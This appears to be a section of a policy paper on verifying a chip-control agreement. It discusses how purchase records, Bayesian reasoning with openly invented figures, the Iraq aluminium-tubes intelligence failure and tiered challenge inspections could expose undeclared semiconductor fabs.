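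A mature-node fab can also start making advanced chips without announcing it. *US Orders Halt on Chip Equipment Shipments to China's No. 2 Chipmaker*, citing Reuters, reports that SiCarrier helped Hua Hong start unannounced 7 nm work. Washington then sent letters to Lam, Applied Materials and KLA to halt shipments to two Hua Hong plants, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026). Had an agreement been in force, orders placed before the letters would have looked like ordinary purchases by a declared fab.

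An undeclared fab's purchases would be hardest to tell apart from those of a declared advanced fab next door. Patel and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe two SMIC buildings joined by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. One building makes advanced logic and is on the US government's list of restricted companies. The other officially runs only older processes and can import many tools that its neighbour cannot. Patel and colleagues consider the two effectively one fab and doubt that the tools in one building serve only that building. They also used satellite images to find unlisted fabs beside listed ones, including one that Pengjin was building across the street from PXW, a restricted logic maker.

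Several parts of this account are open to dispute. Patel and colleagues infer the sharing from the layout and the incentives rather than from an observed transfer. McCaul (2024), in *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement*, repeats the claim about the bridge but cites only SemiAnalysis for it, so the letter is not an independent source. McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also called SMIC's 7 nm chips a "smoking gun" for a breach of export law. Fortune (2024) cited unnamed people who said that SMIC had used machines from Applied Materials and Lam to make a 7 nm chip for Huawei in 2023. That supports the claim that the advanced line had American tools, but doesn't show when or how they got there. McCaul's letter notes that the 2020 restrictions covered only tools "uniquely capable" of making chips at 10 nm and below. SMIC could therefore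 probably have bought many other tools lawfully before the rules tightened in October 2022.

Remote data from the tools might distinguish an undeclared fab from lawful demand, but Patel and colleagues say that Chinese national security law forbids American companies to share this data with foreign parties. McCaul wanted checks at every SMIC site and a pause in licences if China refused them.

An arms control verifier could avoid much of this dispute by treating both buildings as one site with one set of accounts. Which building received a bottle of resist would then not matter, as long as inspectors could count every wafer that left either one. McGuire argues that controls on named companies cannot keep up with China's building programme and complex corporate structures. Accounts organised by company name would have the same weakness, so the verifier should define the site by its fences,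 bridges and shared storerooms.

### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule can also combine several signals. All the figures in this example are invented. A verifier starts with a 1 percent suspicion that a state has an undeclared fab, and then sees three things:

- Declared fabs buy more focus rings than their production explains.
- They also buy more immersion resist than it explains.
- A laser maker's records show ArF chambers going to an address with no declared scanner.

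Each of the two purchasing signals appears 60 percent of the time if there is a hidden fab and 20 percent of the time if there is none, a ratio of 3. The delivery appears 40 percent of the time with a hidden fab and 1 percent without, a ratio of 40. Multiplying 3 × 3 × 40 gives 360, which would raise the probability of a hidden fab from 1 percent to 78 percent.

That multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent, and a lawful expansion could cause all three. A chipmaker adding a production line stocks up on rings and resist, and may install a scanner before it files the declaration. Suppose such an expansion has a one in five chance of happening. During an expansion, each purchasing signal appears 80 percent of the time and the delivery 4 percent. Without one, the figures are 5 percent and 0.25 percent. The overall rate of each signal in honest trade is the same as before, but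 the signals are now more likely to appear together.

If there is no hidden fab, all three signals appear with a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.04, or about 0.5 percent. (The chance that they coincide without an expansion adds almost nothing.) If a hidden fab produces both purchasing signals half the time and, independently, the delivery 40 percent of the time, all three appear with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. All three are therefore about 39 times as likely to appear with a hidden fab as without one.

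| Evidence | Combined ratio | Probability of a hidden fab |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% |
| One purchasing signal | 3 | 3% |
| Both purchasing signals, treated as independent | 9 | 8% |
| Both, allowing for a possible expansion | 3.8 | 4% |
| All three, treated as independent | 360 | 78% |
| All three, allowing for a possible expansion | 39 | 28% |

The second purchasing signal adds almost nothing once the verifier allows for an expansion, so collecting a third or fourth of the same kind would not be worth the time. Finding out whether anyone is expanding would help far more. If it were certain that no one was, these figures would put the probability of an undeclared fab above 99 percent, but only because the example has no other innocent explanation. In reality, a dealer might have stored the chambers at the address, or someone might have mistyped the address.

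Reports from a shared source can be mistaken for independent confirmation, just as signs with a shared cause can. The WMD Commission, the presidential commission that examined American intelligence on Iraq, found in its *Case Study* that daily reports on one topic had looked like confirmation even when they all came from one source.

### The aluminium tubes

The same commission examined a case in which analysts mistook a purchase for evidence of a secret plant. In late 2000 or early 2001 a Jordanian trading company acting for Iraq ordered 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, which a Chinese manufacturer agreed to make. *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) gives their size as 81 millimetres across and 900 long, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. The CIA concluded that they were for rotors, the spinning cylinders inside the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Jordan seized the first 2,000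 or so in 2001. In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies agreed that Iraq's pursuit of such tubes was "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The Department of Energy, which had the centrifuge experts, and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the judgement about the tubes.

Iraq wanted the aluminium tubes for artillery rockets. After the 1991 war it had declared 160,000 tubes of the same dimensions for that purpose, and inspectors had seen thousands of them. Its other purchases did not fit a centrifuge plant either. Albright points out that the 25,000 centrifuges in the CIA's estimate would also have needed 50,000 bearings, 25,000 casings and 50,000 end caps. Nobody detected Iraq buying these, although it had done little to hide the tube orders. A verifier can apply the same test to a suspected fab by checking whether an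 unexplained photoresist order comes with orders for etch-chamber rings, laser gas and mask blanks.

Iraq bought the tubes through intermediaries and specified very tight tolerances in its later orders, both of which seemed to point to centrifuges. But UN sanctions banned such imports whatever their purpose, so a rocket maker had the same reason to hide them. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, traced most of the tight tolerances to a committee that in 2000 had tried to make the rockets more accurate by limiting differences in weight. One engineer then demanded tubes twice as uniform as he reportedly needed, to be sure they would pass military inspection. This explanation is imperfect, because the tubes Iraq later made itself fell short of the specification, which suggests the rockets may not have needed it.

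Chinese chipmakers under American export controls also have good reason to buy through intermediaries to protect their lawful production. Front companies are therefore much weaker evidence of an undeclared fab than they would be in an open market. They would be stronger evidence under an agreement that let declared fabs buy openly.

The commission concluded that a reasonable suspicion had become a presumption. Analysts called the rocket explanation a cover story, so they counted both confirming and contradicting facts in favour of centrifuges. Under Bayes' rule, a fact that an analyst would accept as support whichever way it turned out has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

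Inspectors reached the right answer within months of gaining access by comparing design papers, purchase records, committee minutes and samples, and by interviewing the Iraqis involved. In March 2003, IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* reported to the UN Security Council that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. Inspections stopped on 17 March, and the invasion began three days later. IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) notes that staff were still analysing about 4,000 pages and 100 gigabytes of data from trading companies and purchasing departments. The war had other justifications, and accounts differ on why the error lasted. Albright blames a flawed vote among agencies and an administration that needed support for war, while the commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements.

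### From a question to a challenge inspection

The level of suspicion that justifies action by a verifier depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If missing a hidden fab would be ten times as harmful as a needless inspection, inspecting is worthwhile once the probability of a hidden fab exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. A question is far less burdensome than an inspection, so it is worth asking at a much lower probability. The levels below are suggestions, and their probabilities use the same invented scale as the example.

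| Suspicion | What the verifier does | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3% | Keeps watching and asks the supplier to check its records | Routine |
| 3–10% | Asks the state to explain, and asks declared fabs about expansions | 30 days |
| 10–30% | Visits the supplier and the stated recipient, and compares lot and serial numbers | Days |
| Over 30%, or a refusal at any lower level | Demands a challenge inspection of a named site | 1–2 days |

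Most enquiries should end at the first two levels. Between May 2002 and March 2003 the IAEA reviewed 9,965 communications about contracts to supply Iraq. It needed more information on 366 and found prohibited items in nine.

In the 30 days allowed for an explanation, the reference fab could finish more than three times as many chips as would matter under the MIRI draft. The verifier should therefore ask for records and seal the relevant stock on the day it sends the question.

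A challenge inspection also needs a specific site. The verifier might be 60 percent sure that the country has an undeclared fab and still have no site that is more than 5 percent likely to be it. Nuclear inspectors usually get leads on suspect sites from intelligence agencies. They investigate such sites much more often under the Additional Protocol, which lowers the political bar for doing so, as Baker notes. An agreement on chips could lower the bar further by giving each side a yearly quota of challenge inspections that it is expected to use, so that a request would not amount to an accusation.

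A suspected fab would be easier to check than Iraq's aluminum tubes, which had more than one use, so the dispute was about what the buyer intended to do with them. An immersion scanner is as big as a bus and needs a cleanroom with its own power, air and water. A state could hardly remove all of that in two days. Inspectors who reached the right building could tell within hours whether it was a fab, without learning what chips it made.
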